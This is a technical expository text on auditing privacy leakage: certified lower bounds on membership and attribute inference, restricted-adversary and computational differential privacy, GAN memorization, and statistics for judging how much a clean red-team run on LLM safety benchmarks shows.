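The auditor's bound needs no further penalty for the size of the network class, because she makes no claim about the network she trained. She applies Hoeffding's inequality only to $\eta_k$, which depends on the population and not on her sample. Learning theory usually adds this penalty when a developer wants to know how a trained network will do on fresh data. The training sample helped to choose that network, so the developer needs a bound that holds for all networks in the class at once, and for neural networks such bounds are often too loose to use.

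Overfitting can therefore weaken the certificate but can't make it false. A network that memorises some of the examples has a lower $\hat L$, so the auditor certifies less. Diaz and colleagues note that a network with $k \ge 2n$ neurons can memorise all of them, in which case $\hat L = 0$ and she certifies nothing.

### The Barron constant and the other assumptions

The Fourier transform $\hat\eta(\omega)$ splits a function into waves and gives the amplitude of the wave at each frequency $\omega$. The Barron constant adds up the amplitudes, each multiplied by its frequency:

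$$C = \frac{1}{(2\pi)^{q/2}} \int \|\omega\| \, |\hat\eta(\omega)| \, d\omega,$$

where $q$ is the number of values in $T$. For the curve $\tanh(\mu t)$ it comes to exactly $\mu$, the slope at the steepest point. A best attack that jumps or oscillates quickly has a large constant or an infinite one, and then the theorem gives no useful bound.

$C$ describes the best possible attack, which the auditor can't observe. She can't infer anything about that attack from her network's failure unless she has independent reason to believe that the attack is fairly smooth.

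The theorem also requires that members and non-members produce the same range of outputs, that this range is closed and bounded, and that the ratio of their probability densities is smooth. A memorised record with a score that no non-member could get would break the first condition. Diaz and colleagues point out that a developer can enforce all three by adding a little random noise to $T$ and cutting off extreme values. But the certificate then covers only the noisy output, so the deployed model has to add the same noise. With very little noise, $C$ may still be enormous.

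Finally, the auditor must really reach the minimum $\hat L$, which is an assumption about her training.

### A worked example

Diaz and colleagues tested the theorem on a case where they could calculate everything. Each person's features are drawn from a Gaussian distribution centred on one of two opposite points, depending on the person's secret. The audited model is a linear classifier whose output $T$ follows a normal distribution with variance 1 and mean $+\mu$ or $-\mu$, cut off at $\pm 3$. The number $\mu$ measures how closely the classifier's direction lines up with the direction that separates the two groups. At $\mu = 0$ the output reveals nothing about the secret.

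The best attack is $\tanh(\mu t)$, so $C = \mu$, and $D = 6$. With $\mu = 0.1$, $n = 100{,}000$ examples, $k = 1{,}000$ neurons and $\delta = 0.01$, the three terms are

$$2.6^2 \sqrt{\frac{\log 100}{200{,}000}} \approx 0.032, \qquad \frac{0.6^2}{1{,}000} \approx 0.0004, \qquad \frac{4 \times 0.6}{\sqrt{1{,}000}} \approx 0.076.$$

They trained more than 500 networks from random starting points and kept the lowest loss, which was very close to the true minimum of about 0.99. Subtracting the three terms leaves about 0.88. So with 99% confidence, no attacker who sees $T$ can get the loss below 0.88, however large her network or computer. For the values of $\mu$ they tried, from 0.01 to 0.1, the certified loss was between 97% and 89% of the measured loss.

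The example favors the auditor because the curve $\tanh(\mu t)$ has exactly the shape of a single neuron in her network. One neuron could therefore represent the best attack with no approximation error, so the experiment is a fair test of the sampling part of the theorem but hardly tests the approximation part.

### From loss to advantage

A loss of 0.88 out of 1 sounds reassuring, but the rest of an audit usually deals in advantage. An attacker who sees $T = t$ should guess the sign of $\eta(t)$, and she will be right with probability $(1 + |\eta(t)|)/2$. Her advantage is therefore the average of $|\eta(T)|$. The best loss is $L^* = 1 - E[\eta(T)^2]$, and an average is never larger than the corresponding root-mean-square, so

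$$\text{Adv} = E|\eta(T)| \;\le\; \sqrt{E[\eta(T)^2]} = \sqrt{1 - L^*}.$$

With $L^* \ge 0.88$, the certificate allows an advantage of up to $\sqrt{0.12} \approx 0.35$, or about 67% accuracy. The best attack in this example has a true advantage of about 0.08.

The square root makes small leaks hard to certify. At $\mu = 0.01$ the certified loss is about 0.97, which still allows an advantage of 0.17, although the true advantage is 0.008. To match the limit of 0.050 that differential privacy gives at $\varepsilon = 0.1$, an auditor needs $L^* \ge 0.9975$, so her error terms must total less than 0.0025. Even if $T$ reveals nothing and $C$ is 0, she needs nearly 6 million examples under Hoeffding's inequality.

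### A term that should be zero

Most of the loss of certainty in the worked example came from the term $4DC/\sqrt{k}$, and it doesn't need to be there. It appears when one compares the network $\eta_k$ with the best attack:

$$L(\eta_k) - L^* = E\big[(\eta_k - \eta)^2\big] + 2E\big[(\eta - \eta_k)(S - \eta)\big].$$

The first part is at most $(DC)^2/k$ by Barron's theorem. Diaz and colleagues bounded the second part by its largest conceivable size, $4DC/\sqrt{k}$, but it is zero because the conditional mean is orthogonal to its own error. Among cases with the same output $t$, the difference $\eta - \eta_k$ is fixed and $S - \eta$ averages to zero, because $\eta(t)$ is by definition the average of $S$ in those cases. Their product therefore averages to zero for every $t$.

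Without this term, the gap in the example drops from 0.109 to 0.033. The certified loss rises to about 0.957, and the permitted advantage falls to about 0.21.

The correction also makes small networks much more useful. To reduce the old term to 0.005, the auditor would have needed about 230,000 neurons, and a network of that size can memorise all 100,000 examples. After the correction, the remaining approximation error is $0.36/k$, so 100 neurons bring it below 0.004.

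### Adding noise to control the constant

*Lower Bounds for the Minimum Mean-Square Error via Neural Network-based Estimation* (Diaz, Kairouz and Sankar, 2021) returns to the problem of the unknown Barron constant, though it keeps the unnecessary term. In this approach, the developer adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ to a quantity $X$ before anyone sees it. The noise blurs the boundary between the two groups, so the best attack on the noisy version must vary slowly whatever the data look like. In the simplest case, where $X$ is the secret itself, the best attack is $\tanh(x/\sigma^2)$ and the constant is exactly $1/\sigma^2$.

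For a general $X$ between $-1$ and $1$, they proved an upper bound on the constant. Under mild conditions on how the two groups overlap, it shrinks like $\log(\sigma)/\sigma^2$ when the noise is strong, which is nearly the best possible rate. When the noise is weak, it grows no faster than $\log(1/\sigma)/\sigma^4$.

The rate is good, but the general bound can be loose. In the earlier Gaussian example, rescaled so that $\sigma = 10$ and nearly all of $X$ is close to $\pm 1$, the true constant is about 0.01, but the general bound gives about 0.35. If the developer cuts the output off at $\pm 30$, as before, an auditor with 100,000 examples who relies on the general bound gets a sampling term of about 2.6, even though the loss can't exceed 1. To get a useful bound, she would have to know more about her data than the theorem requires or collect billions of examples.

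The bound is worse for outputs with many numbers. For an output of $q$ numbers, the general bound contains a factor that grows roughly like $e^{q/2}$. This factor is already about 2,800 at $q = 20$, and it has more than 200 digits for a classifier that reports 1,000 class scores. The true constant may be far smaller, but the auditor would need another way to show that.

The same paper has a variant that passes the network's output through a fixed $\tanh$, which keeps it between $-1$ and $1$. The sampling term then no longer depends on the Barron constant, and in the Gaussian example it falls from 0.032 to 0.019.

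In 2021, Diaz and colleagues saw three obstacles to using a modern deep network instead: nobody had an equivalent of Barron's theorem for deep networks, it is harder to guarantee that training has reached the minimum, and deep networks are so flexible that $\hat L$ would probably be zero.

### Linear models, better statistics and fresh data

Welfert, Stromberg and colleagues (2025), in *Lower Bounds on the MMSE of Adversarially Inferring Sensitive Features*, drop the Barron constant altogether. They imagine a healthcare company that adds noise to patient data before releasing it and asks an internal red team whether a genetic predisposition can still be inferred. The red team picks any class of models it likes, including linear ones (a weighted sum of the inputs, squeezed into the range from 0 to 1 by an S-shaped curve). The bound is

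$$L^* \;\ge\; \hat L - \epsilon_C - \epsilon_A,$$

where $\epsilon_C$ is the sampling error and $\epsilon_A$ is the mean squared distance between the best attack and the best model in the class. Their proof uses orthogonality, so the unnecessary term never appears. They code the secret as 0 or 1, which makes every loss a quarter of what it was above. Blind guessing about a balanced secret now has a loss of 0.25.

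They also replace Hoeffding's inequality with one of Bernstein's type, which takes account of how much the squared errors actually vary. This suits audits very well. If the secret is well protected, the best model answers close to one half every time, its squared error is close to a quarter every time, and an average of nearly equal numbers is very reliable. Here is what each improvement does for the Gaussian example, on the original scale:

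| Version of the bound | Certified loss | Advantage still allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Original theorem | 0.88 | 0.35 |
| Unnecessary term removed | 0.957 | 0.21 |
| Network output also kept between −1 and 1 | 0.970 | 0.17 |
| Bernstein's inequality in place of Hoeffding's | 0.987 | 0.11 |

The last row is fairly close to the true value of 0.08, but it requires the error variance of the best model in the class. Welfert and colleagues acknowledge that a real auditor doesn't have this variance.

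The paper's experiments mostly used much less data. One test used a secret bit that is 1 with probability 1/4, flipped at random a quarter of the time and then blurred with noise. A linear model trained on 500 examples gave a bound that the paper calls quite tight, with a sampling error of about 0.05. That description is fair on a plot of losses, but for a balanced secret, an error of 0.05 on the loss scale would be 0.2 on the original scale and would allow an advantage of 0.45 even after a perfect null result.

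Next they drew the two groups from Gaussian distributions of different widths, so that the best attack was a quadratic function, and increased the number of dimensions. With small samples, the linear bounds remained informative up to 20 dimensions, but networks with only 10 hidden neurons overfitted, and their bounds became uninformative beyond 7 dimensions. With 20,000 examples, the networks gave tight bounds at every dimension tested.

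The hardest data set alternates clusters from the two groups around a circle, so no straight line can separate them. With three clusters per group, $\epsilon_A$ was 0.1258 for the linear model and 0.0006 for the small network. An auditor who used the linear model here and ignored $\epsilon_A$ would seriously underestimate the best attack. Her measured loss could be as high as 0.25, the score for blind guessing, while the true minimum is at most 0.25 − 0.1258, or about 0.124. On the original scale that is a loss of 0.50, and since $|\eta|$ is never smaller than $\eta^2$, the best attack has an advantage of at least 0.50.

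Welfert and colleagues could subtract the right $\epsilon_A$ only because they had designed the data, knew the formula for the best attack and could draw a million samples to estimate the distance. For real data, they suggest using a network flexible enough to make $\epsilon_A$ practically zero and enough examples to prevent overfitting. This works if the network is flexible enough, but that is again an assumption about an attack nobody has seen.

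Welfert and colleagues also tried to get around overfitting by measuring the loss on fresh examples. On average, a trained model's loss on fresh data is at least $L^*$, so by itself it can only show that an attack works. To get a lower bound on $L^*$, the auditor must subtract an estimate of how much the model overfitted, which brings back the complexity penalty that the original argument had avoided. They estimated this penalty from the size of the compressed network file, about 3 kilobytes or 24,000 bits. With 50,000 training examples, the penalty is about 0.41, while blind guessing has a loss of 0.25, so the bound was worthless. Reducing the penalty to 0.05 would take more than 3 million examples.

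### When training falls short

All these bounds assume that the auditor has found the true minimum $\hat L$. In practice she has only the loss of the network she trained, which is at least $\hat L$. If that loss is higher, she computes the bound from too large a number and certifies protection that may not exist.

In the Gaussian example with a real leak, $\mu = 0.5$, the best loss is about 0.80 and the best attack has an advantage of 0.38. An auditor who trains her network properly measures a loss of about 0.80, subtracts 0.129 for sampling and approximation, and correctly reports that the advantage is at most 0.57. If her training stalls and the network always answers 0, she measures a loss of 1, subtracts the same 0.129, and falsely certifies an advantage of at most 0.36. Collecting a million examples lowers her false limit to 0.22. Checking the network on fresh data won't reveal the problem,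 because a network that always answers 0 has the same loss on any data.

Diaz and colleagues note in their first paper that finding the minimum is in general NP-hard, so no efficient method can work in every case unless P equals NP. In their second, they assume an auditor with infinite computational power, which is an odd assumption for a certificate meant to cover attackers with unlimited computers. For a single score and a gentle curve, hundreds of training runs are probably good enough, and in their experiment the results agreed with the known answer. An auditor of a real model can't check for that agreement, and training reliably fails to find some functions that a network can represent.

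The auditor can avoid this problem if the model's output takes only a limited number of values, such as a class label or a score rounded to the nearest 5%. She then doesn't need a neural network, because averaging $S$ separately for each output value gives the exact minimum. Diaz and colleagues prove that the gap is then at most $2\sqrt{2\log(1/\delta)/n}$, with no Barron constant and no smoothness condition. With 100,000 examples this is 0.019, so a clean null result limits every attacker to an advantage of about 0.14. If the audit used rounded scores, the deployed model must release only those, because the certificate doesn't cover attackers who see the digits that rounding removed.

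### Who and what the certificate covers

The certified quantity is an average over the population. The model discussed earlier had memorised 80 of 10,000 records. If its output exposes those 80 people almost with certainty and reveals nothing about the others, the best loss is about 0.992, which looks safer than the 0.99 in the Gaussian example. Taken alone, the corrected certificate of 0.957 would be compatible with 430 such people in every 10,000.

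The bound also covers only attackers who see $T$ alone. In the membership version, $T$ is the score without the record it belongs to, whereas the attacker in the usual membership game also gets the record. Suppose that for half of the records, members score about 0.9 and non-members about 0.6, and that for the other half the scores are reversed. Members and non-members then have the same overall distribution of scores, so the best loss from the score alone is 1 and an auditor could correctly certify almost complete protection. But an attacker who could also see which half a record belongs to would get every membership right.

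A real attacker may also send the model altered copies of the record, train her own models for comparison, or have watched the training. *Adversary Instantiation* (2021) measured how much such access matters for models trained with differential privacy. The measured leakage was far below the proved limit in the most realistic setting, but reached that limit when the attacker had full capabilities. An auditor can account for some of this access by adding the record and the extra answers to $T$. Each addition gives $T$ more dimensions, so the auditor needs a new argument that the best attack is still smooth, and usually a larger network and many more examples.

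## The restricted answer: certify against a named class of adversaries only

An auditor sometimes needs a guarantee against only some attackers. A hospital may release noisy statistics to researchers who have agreed to compute only weighted sums of them. A bank may want to be sure that its own linear credit score doesn't favor men over women on average. In both cases, a bound that covers one class of procedures could be enough, and it may require less noise than a bound that covers all procedures.

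### Capacity bounded differential privacy

Chaudhuri, Imola and Machanavajjhala (2019), in *Capacity Bounded Differential Privacy*, worked out a version of differential privacy for this purpose. They start from a divergence, a number that is 0 when two distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. Let $P$ be the distribution of an algorithm's output on one dataset, and $Q$ its distribution after one person's record changes. Many divergences can be written as a search for the best scoring function $h$:

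$$D_f(P,Q) = \sup_{h \in \mathcal{F}} \; E_P[h(x)] - E_Q[f^*(h(x))].$$

The adversary wants a score that is high on outputs from $P$ and low on outputs from $Q$. The fixed function $f^*$ determines the type of divergence; for the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, $f^*(s) = e^{s-1}$. If $\mathcal{F}$ contains all functions, the result is the ordinary divergence. A restricted divergence replaces $\mathcal{F}$ with a smaller class $\mathcal{H}$, such as all linear functions or all two-layer networks. An algorithm is capacity bounded private with parameter $\epsilon$ if the restricted divergence is at most $\epsilon$ for every pair of datasets that differ in one person. This definition limits the functions the adversary may use but not her computing power.

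The usual way to make a number private is to add random noise to it, drawn from either a Laplace or a Gaussian distribution. Suppose one person can change the number by at most 1. For noise of scale 1, the formulas of Chaudhuri and colleagues give these values, where lower means more private:

| Noise | Divergence | Linear adversaries | All adversaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace | KL | 0.23 | 0.37 |
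| Gaussian | KL | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Laplace | Rényi, order 5 | at most 0.71 | 0.85 |
| Gaussian | Rényi, order 5 | at most 0.93 | 2.50 |

High-order Rényi divergence gives extra weight to rare outputs that are far more likely under one dataset than the other. The KL figure for Gaussian noise doesn't improve, because the best function for separating two Gaussians of equal width is already linear.

The improvement for Laplace noise, from 0.37 to 0.23, gives no protection against the most obvious linear attack. The definition measures a linear adversary by averages of her score, but an attacker who has to say which dataset produced the output must turn the score into a yes or no. With Laplace noise, the best way to do that is to check which side of the midpoint the output falls on. This test is a linear classifier, and its advantage is $1 - e^{-1/2}$, or about 0.39, the most that any attacker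 can get.

### Which post-processing is safe

Under ordinary differential privacy, nothing anyone does to the output afterwards can weaken the guarantee. Chaudhuri and colleagues point out that this property can't hold in full when the guarantee covers only a restricted class of adversaries, since otherwise it would cover all adversaries.

They prove a conditional version. Suppose somebody applies a function $g$ to the output, and an adversary then applies a function $i$ to the result. The adversary has in effect applied $i \circ g$ to the original output, so the original guarantee covers her if every such combination belongs to $\mathcal{H}$.

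A linear function of a linear function is linear, so rescaling the output or taking weighted sums of it is safe against linear adversaries. Chaudhuri and colleagues use this for the matrix mechanism, which adds noise to one set of totals and then answers many other queries with weighted sums of the noisy totals. Squaring the output or comparing it with a cutoff is nonlinear, so an adversary that does either is outside the class.

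They also show that, under mild conditions on the class, the parameters of several releases add up if all the releases are fixed in advance. They leave open whether this holds when an analyst chooses the second query after seeing the answer to the first, which is how most people analyze data.

### Equal means, different spreads

Here is an extreme case of what a restricted guarantee can miss. Suppose an algorithm's output follows the normal distribution $N(0,1)$ if a certain record is in the data, and $N(0,4)$ if it isn't. Both distributions have mean 0, but the second has twice the standard deviation.

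A linear score $ax + b$ averages $b$ in both cases, so a test that compares average scores has zero advantage. The KL divergence restricted to linear functions is also 0, which is the best certificate possible under the definition.

Now suppose the attacker squares the output and guesses $N(0,1)$ whenever $x^2$ is below 1.85, where the two densities are equal. She guesses $N(0,1)$ 82.6% of the time when the output comes from $N(0,1)$ and 50.3% of the time when it comes from $N(0,4)$, so her advantage from a single output is about 0.32. With a hundred independent outputs, she could estimate the variance and would almost never be wrong.

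The adversary can get an advantage of 0.16 without squaring $x$. She uses a linear score with a cutoff, guessing $N(0,4)$ whenever $x$ is above 1.36.

AI researchers use this equal-means condition in concept erasure, the editing of a model's internal representations to remove information about a concept such as gender. *LEACE* (2023) proves that the groups have equal means exactly when no linear predictor of the concept can beat a constant guess under any convex loss, such as squared error. The paper's method, also called LEACE, edits the representations to meet that condition.

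*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) warns that a linear score can still be informative when used to rank people. Suppose every woman scores 0, while 90% of men score 1 and the other 10% score −9. Both groups average 0, but a randomly chosen man outscores a randomly chosen woman 90% of the time.

A slightly richer class removes this blind spot. *On the Discrimination-Generalization Trade-off in GANs* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) shows that two distributions are the same if every single-neuron network has an advantage of exactly zero in telling them apart. But an auditor with a finite sample can establish only that an advantage is small, not that it is exactly zero, and the advantage can be small even when the two distributions hardly overlap.

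### A generator that replays its training data

Generative adversarial networks (GANs) are the clearest example. A GAN has a generator, which produces artificial samples such as images, and a discriminator, which classifies samples as real or artificial. Developers train the two against each other until the discriminator does no better than guessing. That doesn't prove that the generator has learned the real distribution.

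Arora, Ge and colleagues (2017), in *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)*, proved that the failure of every discriminator of a given size doesn't rule out memorization. Their result covers a generator that stores $m$ real samples and outputs one at random. If the discriminator has $p$ parameters, no setting of those parameters gives an advantage above $\epsilon$ once $m$ exceeds roughly $p/\epsilon^2$, up to constants and a logarithmic factor.

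The proof is a counting argument, and it is simplest if each parameter takes 32 bits, so that there are at most $2^{32p}$ different discriminators. Pick one of them and draw $m$ real samples for the generator to store. By Hoeffding's inequality, the discriminator's average output on the stored samples differs from its average on the whole real distribution by more than $\epsilon$ with probability at most $2e^{-2m\epsilon^2}$. The probability that this happens for even one of the discriminators is therefore at most

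$$2 \cdot 2^{32p} \cdot e^{-2m\epsilon^2},$$

which becomes tiny once $m$ exceeds about $11p/\epsilon^2$. (Arora and colleagues allow continuous parameters and cover them with a fine grid.)

For a discriminator with 10,000 parameters and $\epsilon = 0.1$, that is about 11 million samples. No network of that size and design can reliably tell fresh data from a replay of 11 million stored images. Giving the discriminator more real data to train on doesn't help, because the bound already covers every setting of its parameters.

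An attacker outside the class can do far better. If she has the list of stored samples, she can look up each output and get an advantage of essentially 1. Without the list, she can request 10,000 outputs and check for exact repeats. She will find at least one about 99% of the time, whereas fresh draws from a continuous distribution would almost never repeat. The repeat check takes only a few lines of code, but the theorem doesn't cover it because its discriminators evaluate one sample at a time.

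If the training data are medical scans, every image this generator produces is a real patient's scan. A developer who took the discriminator's failure as evidence that the generator had not memorized its training data would approve the generator.

### Computational differential privacy

A limit on an adversary's computing time is harder to get around than a limit on the form of the functions it can use. Computational differential privacy covers every efficient (polynomial-time) adversary. *Towards Separating Computational and Statistical Differential Privacy* (Ghazi, Ilango and colleagues, 2023) states its two main definitions.

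The definition based on indistinguishability keeps the usual inequality but requires it only for efficient adversaries. For every efficient $A$ and every pair of datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one record,

$$\Pr[A(M(D)) = 1] \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[A(M(D')) = 1] + \mu,$$

where $\mu$ is negligible.

The simulation-based definition requires a second algorithm, $M'$, that satisfies ordinary differential privacy. For every dataset $D$, no efficient adversary may be able to tell $M(D)$ from $M'(D)$. The earlier example of training with pseudorandom noise meets this definition because $M'$ can be the same training procedure run with truly random noise. *SoK: Computational and Distributed Differential Privacy for MPC* (Meisingseth and Rechberger, 2025) explains that the algorithm only has to "look" private to a party with limited computing power.

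An algorithm that meets the simulation definition also meets the other definition. To show this, we replace $M(D)$ with $M'(D)$, apply the ordinary guarantee to get to $M'(D')$, and replace that with $M(D')$. The two replacements add at most $(1 + e^{\varepsilon})\mu$ to the bound, a term that is still negligible.

Post-processing is much less of a problem here than for linear adversaries. If someone applies an efficient function, such as squaring, to the output and an efficient adversary attacks the result, the two steps together are still efficient, so the guarantee covers them.

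### What the weaker promise buys

When one trusted organization holds all the data, as in most model training, the answer so far is very little extra accuracy.

Ghazi and colleagues explain why the simulation definition can't help with any task where a program can efficiently check whether an answer is useful. If $M$ gave useful answers noticeably more often than $M'$, that check would efficiently tell them apart. So $M'$ must do the task almost as well, and it has the stronger guarantee.

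The indistinguishability definition leaves more room for tasks that only a computationally private algorithm can do, but earlier work had ruled out many candidates. In 2011, Groce, Katz and Yerukhimovich showed that for many tasks with low-dimensional outputs, including many ordinary statistical ones, a computationally private algorithm can be converted into a statistically private one. Ghazi and colleagues later built the first candidate for a task that requires computational privacy.

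The algorithm must take a dataset of $n$ bits and publish a program that accepts this dataset and rejects every string that differs from it in more than $n^{0.9}$ positions (about 250,000 for a million bits). An attacker with unlimited time can run the program on every possible string until it accepts one, and so recover most of the data. No algorithm that satisfies ordinary differential privacy with reasonable parameters can allow this recovery.

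An efficient attacker can't try $2^n$ strings. Ghazi and colleagues therefore scramble the program with a cryptographic technique called obfuscation, so that reading its code helps no more than running it. The full construction also restricts the task to datasets with a particular hash value and attaches a proof that the program has the required form.

This settles the question of principle if three cryptographic assumptions hold. Ghazi and colleagues find all three plausible. One of them involves a kind of obfuscation whose general form they acknowledge is controversial, but they need only a weaker version. The privacy also fails against an attacker whose running time is slightly more than polynomial, around $n^{\log n}$, because the hash values are short enough to search by guessing. The task itself has no practical use. It was still open in 2025 whether a more natural task would work under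 standard assumptions, according to Haitner, Mazor and colleagues (2025) in *Mildly Accurate Computationally Differentially Private Inner Product Protocols Imply Oblivious Transfer*.

The computational promise is far more valuable when two organizations hold different parts of the data and don't trust each other. Suppose each has a list of $n$ entries, all $+1$ or $-1$, and they want to measure how strongly the lists are correlated by computing the inner product, the sum of the products of matching entries. Under ordinary differential privacy, the error must be at least on the order of $\sqrt{n}$, or about 1,000 for lists of a million entries. If a trusted third party added Laplace noise to the exact answer, the average error at $\varepsilon = 1$ would be only 2.

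With computational differential privacy, the two organizations can use cryptography to do the third party's calculation between themselves, with the same accuracy. The standard tool is oblivious transfer, a protocol in which one party receives one of two messages and the sender doesn't learn which.

The extra accuracy seems to require a tool like oblivious transfer. *Separating Key Agreement and Computational Differential Privacy* (Arora, Chung and colleagues, 2023) showed that key agreement, which lets two strangers establish a shared secret, isn't enough if the protocol uses it only as a black box. Haitner and colleagues then proved that any protocol with an error below roughly $n^{1/6}$ could be used to build oblivious transfer. The extra accuracy therefore depends on a cryptographic assumption, and if someone breaks the oblivious transfer protocol, the privacy can fail too.

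### Keeping attackers inside the class

People who favor restricted guarantees can name a class of adversaries and prove a bound on their success. No red team can do this for a chatbot it has only failed to break. But the bound doesn't cover attackers outside the class, and an attacker has no reason to stay in it.

Chaudhuri and colleagues suggest a contract under which the recipient may compute only certain functions of the output. This could work for a hospital and a few research groups that would face consequences for breaking it. But a contract doesn't bind someone who steals the data, and nobody can tell when someone squares a number on a private laptop.

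The hospital would not limit what an attacker can compute by keeping the output on its own server and answering only requests for linear functions of it. If the output is a single number $x$, a user who asks for $2x + 3$ can work out $x$ and square it on their own computer. If the output is a list of 50 numbers, 50 suitably chosen linear requests reveal the whole list.

The bank from the beginning of this section is in a better position because it controls the procedure it is worried about. If it edits its applicants' representations so that men and women have the same mean, every linear credit score will have the same average for both. The guarantee no longer holds if the bank switches to a deep network. It also covers only overall averages, so the averages for men and women could still differ among, say, applicants who repaid their loans. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* distinguishes equal means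 overall from equal means within each category of the task.

Limits on resources are credible when the defender can enforce them. For example, suppose a server counts queries and stops after 100 answers, each satisfying differential privacy with $\varepsilon = 0.001$. The total $\varepsilon$ is at most 0.1, so no attacker can have an advantage above 0.050, whatever she computes from the answers. But if she opens 50 accounts with 100 answers each, the total rises to 5 and the bound to 0.987, which is almost no protection. The cap has to apply to all users together, or new accounts have to be expensive enough that she can't open many. The cap also fails if the developer publishes the model's weights, because she can then query her own copy without limit.

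A limit on the attacker's time is credible when the secret soon becomes worthless. If a server accepts a six-digit login code for 30 seconds and allows three guesses, an attacker who knows nothing about the code has three chances in a million, however fast her computer. If forging a signature takes a week of computing and the server replaces its key every hour, the attacker will finish after the key has been replaced.

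Private data usually doesn't expire like that. An attacker can record an encrypted message now and decrypt it when she has a better computer or algorithm. She can also keep a copy of a published model trained on patients with an infectious disease, and revealing that somebody was infected may still harm them in twenty years. A certificate for that model would have to cover attackers over the next twenty years as well as today's.

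## The statistical answer: a failed attack is evidence of calculable weight

A statistician can learn from a failed attack without a certificate. She compares how often an unsafe model would pass the same test with how often a safe one would, and revises her belief accordingly. This works even for a chatbot, where nobody has a reduction, a smoothness bound or an enforceable limit on what attackers do. The revision may be large or close to zero, and she can often work out which before running the test.

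### What a clean run rules out

Suppose a red team sends a model 520 prompts and gets no harmful answers. If each prompt independently has probability $p$ of producing harm, the chance of this result is $(1-p)^{520}$. At a harm rate of 1%, the chance is only 0.5%, so a rate that high is hard to believe. At a rate of 0.1%, the chance is 59%, so the result would not be surprising.

The usual 95% upper bound is the rate at which a clean run would have a 5% chance of happening. For $n$ prompts,

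$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

With 520 prompts this gives 0.57%, or about one in 174. It is the zero-failure case of the Clopper–Pearson bound, an exact method that also works when some prompts produce harm. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the result is close to $3/n$, a shortcut statisticians call the rule of three.

The 95% means that a model above the bound would pass the test less than 5% of the time. It doesn't mean that the model has a 95% chance of being below the bound.

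After a single failure, the same claim requires considerably more trials. *CORE-RL* (2026) reports that showing, at 90% confidence, that a system fails less than 5% of the time takes 45 trials if none fails and 77 if one does. Very low failure rates take many trials to establish even when none fails. According to *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026), establishing a failure rate below one in a billion by sampling alone takes about three billion clean runs.

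### Two hypotheses and a ratio

An upper bound doesn't say how far to change one's mind. For that, Kaur compares two hypotheses about the model. Under $H_1$ it is unsafe and produces harm at a rate $p_u$; under $H_0$ it is acceptable and has a lower rate $p_s$. The weight of a clean result is the likelihood ratio

$$\Lambda_0 = \left(\frac{1-p_u}{1-p_s}\right)^n,$$

which is the chance that the unsafe model passes divided by the chance that the acceptable one does. Multiplying the prior odds that the model is unsafe by $\Lambda_0$ gives the new odds. A ratio of 1 means that the test was worthless.

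If an unsafe model has a harm rate of 0.001 and an acceptable one has a rate of 0.0005, the unsafe model gets through 520 adversarial prompts without a harmful output 59% of the time and the acceptable one 77% of the time, a likelihood ratio of 0.77. An auditor who thought the model had a 50% chance of being unsafe should lower that to 44% after it passes, so the result is almost no evidence that the model is acceptable.

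Solving for $n$ gives the number of clean prompts needed to bring the ratio down to a chosen threshold $\tau$:

$$n \ge \frac{\ln \tau}{\ln[(1-p_u)/(1-p_s)]}.$$

Here are Kaur's results when the acceptable model has half the harm rate of the unsafe one:

| Goal | Unsafe rate 1% | Unsafe rate 0.1% | Unsafe rate 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halve the odds that the model is unsafe | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 |
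| Let an unsafe model pass less than 5% of the time | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 |
| Cut the odds tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 |
| Cut the odds a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 |

The second row is what Kaur calls holding false certification below 5%, and it is easy to read too much into it. An auditor who initially gave the unsafe hypothesis a 50% chance should still give it about 18% after 299 clean prompts, because even a model with a 0.5% harm rate would pass only 22% of the time.

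The threshold depends on how bad a mistake would be. If deploying an unsafe model is $L$ times as bad as delaying an acceptable one, and the prior odds are $O_0$, deployment makes sense once the ratio falls to $1/(L O_0)$. A regulator who sets $L$ at 100 and starts from even odds therefore needs the evidence in the last row of the table.

Clean results are weak evidence about very rare harms. With at most 100,000 prompts, a clean result can't halve the odds if the unsafe rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000. Kaur argues that if a catastrophic harm is that rare, developers should stop building larger benchmarks for it and rely on other kinds of evidence, but doesn't claim that any particular harm is that rare.

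Kaur also compares a clean run of 520 prompts with a run containing one harmful output, and finds that at a 1% harm rate the clean run is the stronger evidence. A model with a 1% harm rate should produce about five harmful outputs in 520 prompts, and one with half that rate should produce two or three. A single harmful output therefore also favors the lower rate, but less strongly than none does. If the question is whether the model can produce the output at all, one reproduced failure nearly settles it, while a clean run provides very little evidence.

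### Eight test suites

Kaur applied these formulas on paper to eight widely used test suites of 250 to 2,100 items. Kaur took only the sizes from the suites and assumed the harm rates, guided by published estimates.

Seven of the eight suites have the 299 prompts needed to keep the chance of false certification below 5% when a model's harm rate is 1%, but none has enough when the rate is 0.1%. A model with a 0.1% harm rate would pass all 520 AdvBench prompts 59% of the time and all 313 StrongREJECT prompts 73% of the time.

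Comparing two models' harm rates is harder than putting an upper bound on one model's harm rate. Suppose a developer wants to show that a new version has cut the harm rate from 1% to 0.5%. According to Kaur's simulations, AdvBench would detect that improvement 23% of the time and the largest suite 59% of the time. To detect it 80% of the time, the developer would need about 3,679 prompts for each model.

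These figures don't rank the suites by quality. XSTest mostly measures whether a model refuses harmless requests, and SafetyBench is a multiple-choice quiz. Kaur defends putting all eight suites on one scale because people cite them to support the same kind of claim.

### What counts as one trial

All of this assumes that the trials are independent, and test prompts often aren't. Many suites contain groups of prompts built from one template, and a model that refuses the first version will probably refuse the others. The standard correction divides the number of prompts by the design effect,

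$$1 + (m-1)\rho,$$

where $m$ is the average group size and $\rho$ is the correlation within a group. Groups of 25 with a correlation of only 0.1 give a design effect of 3.4. The 520 prompts are then worth about 153, and the upper bound rises from 0.57% to roughly 1.9%. (Kaur treats this as a rough guide and recommends a model that lets the harm rate vary from group to group.)

Reports can also be unclear about what the developer counted. Kaur's example is the model card for Claude 2, in which Anthropic reported that 4 of 328 prompts had drawn a response worse than a fixed refusal. Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all. If one bad response was enough to flag a prompt, the number of harmful responses, which is what matters for users, may have been anywhere from 4 to 20.

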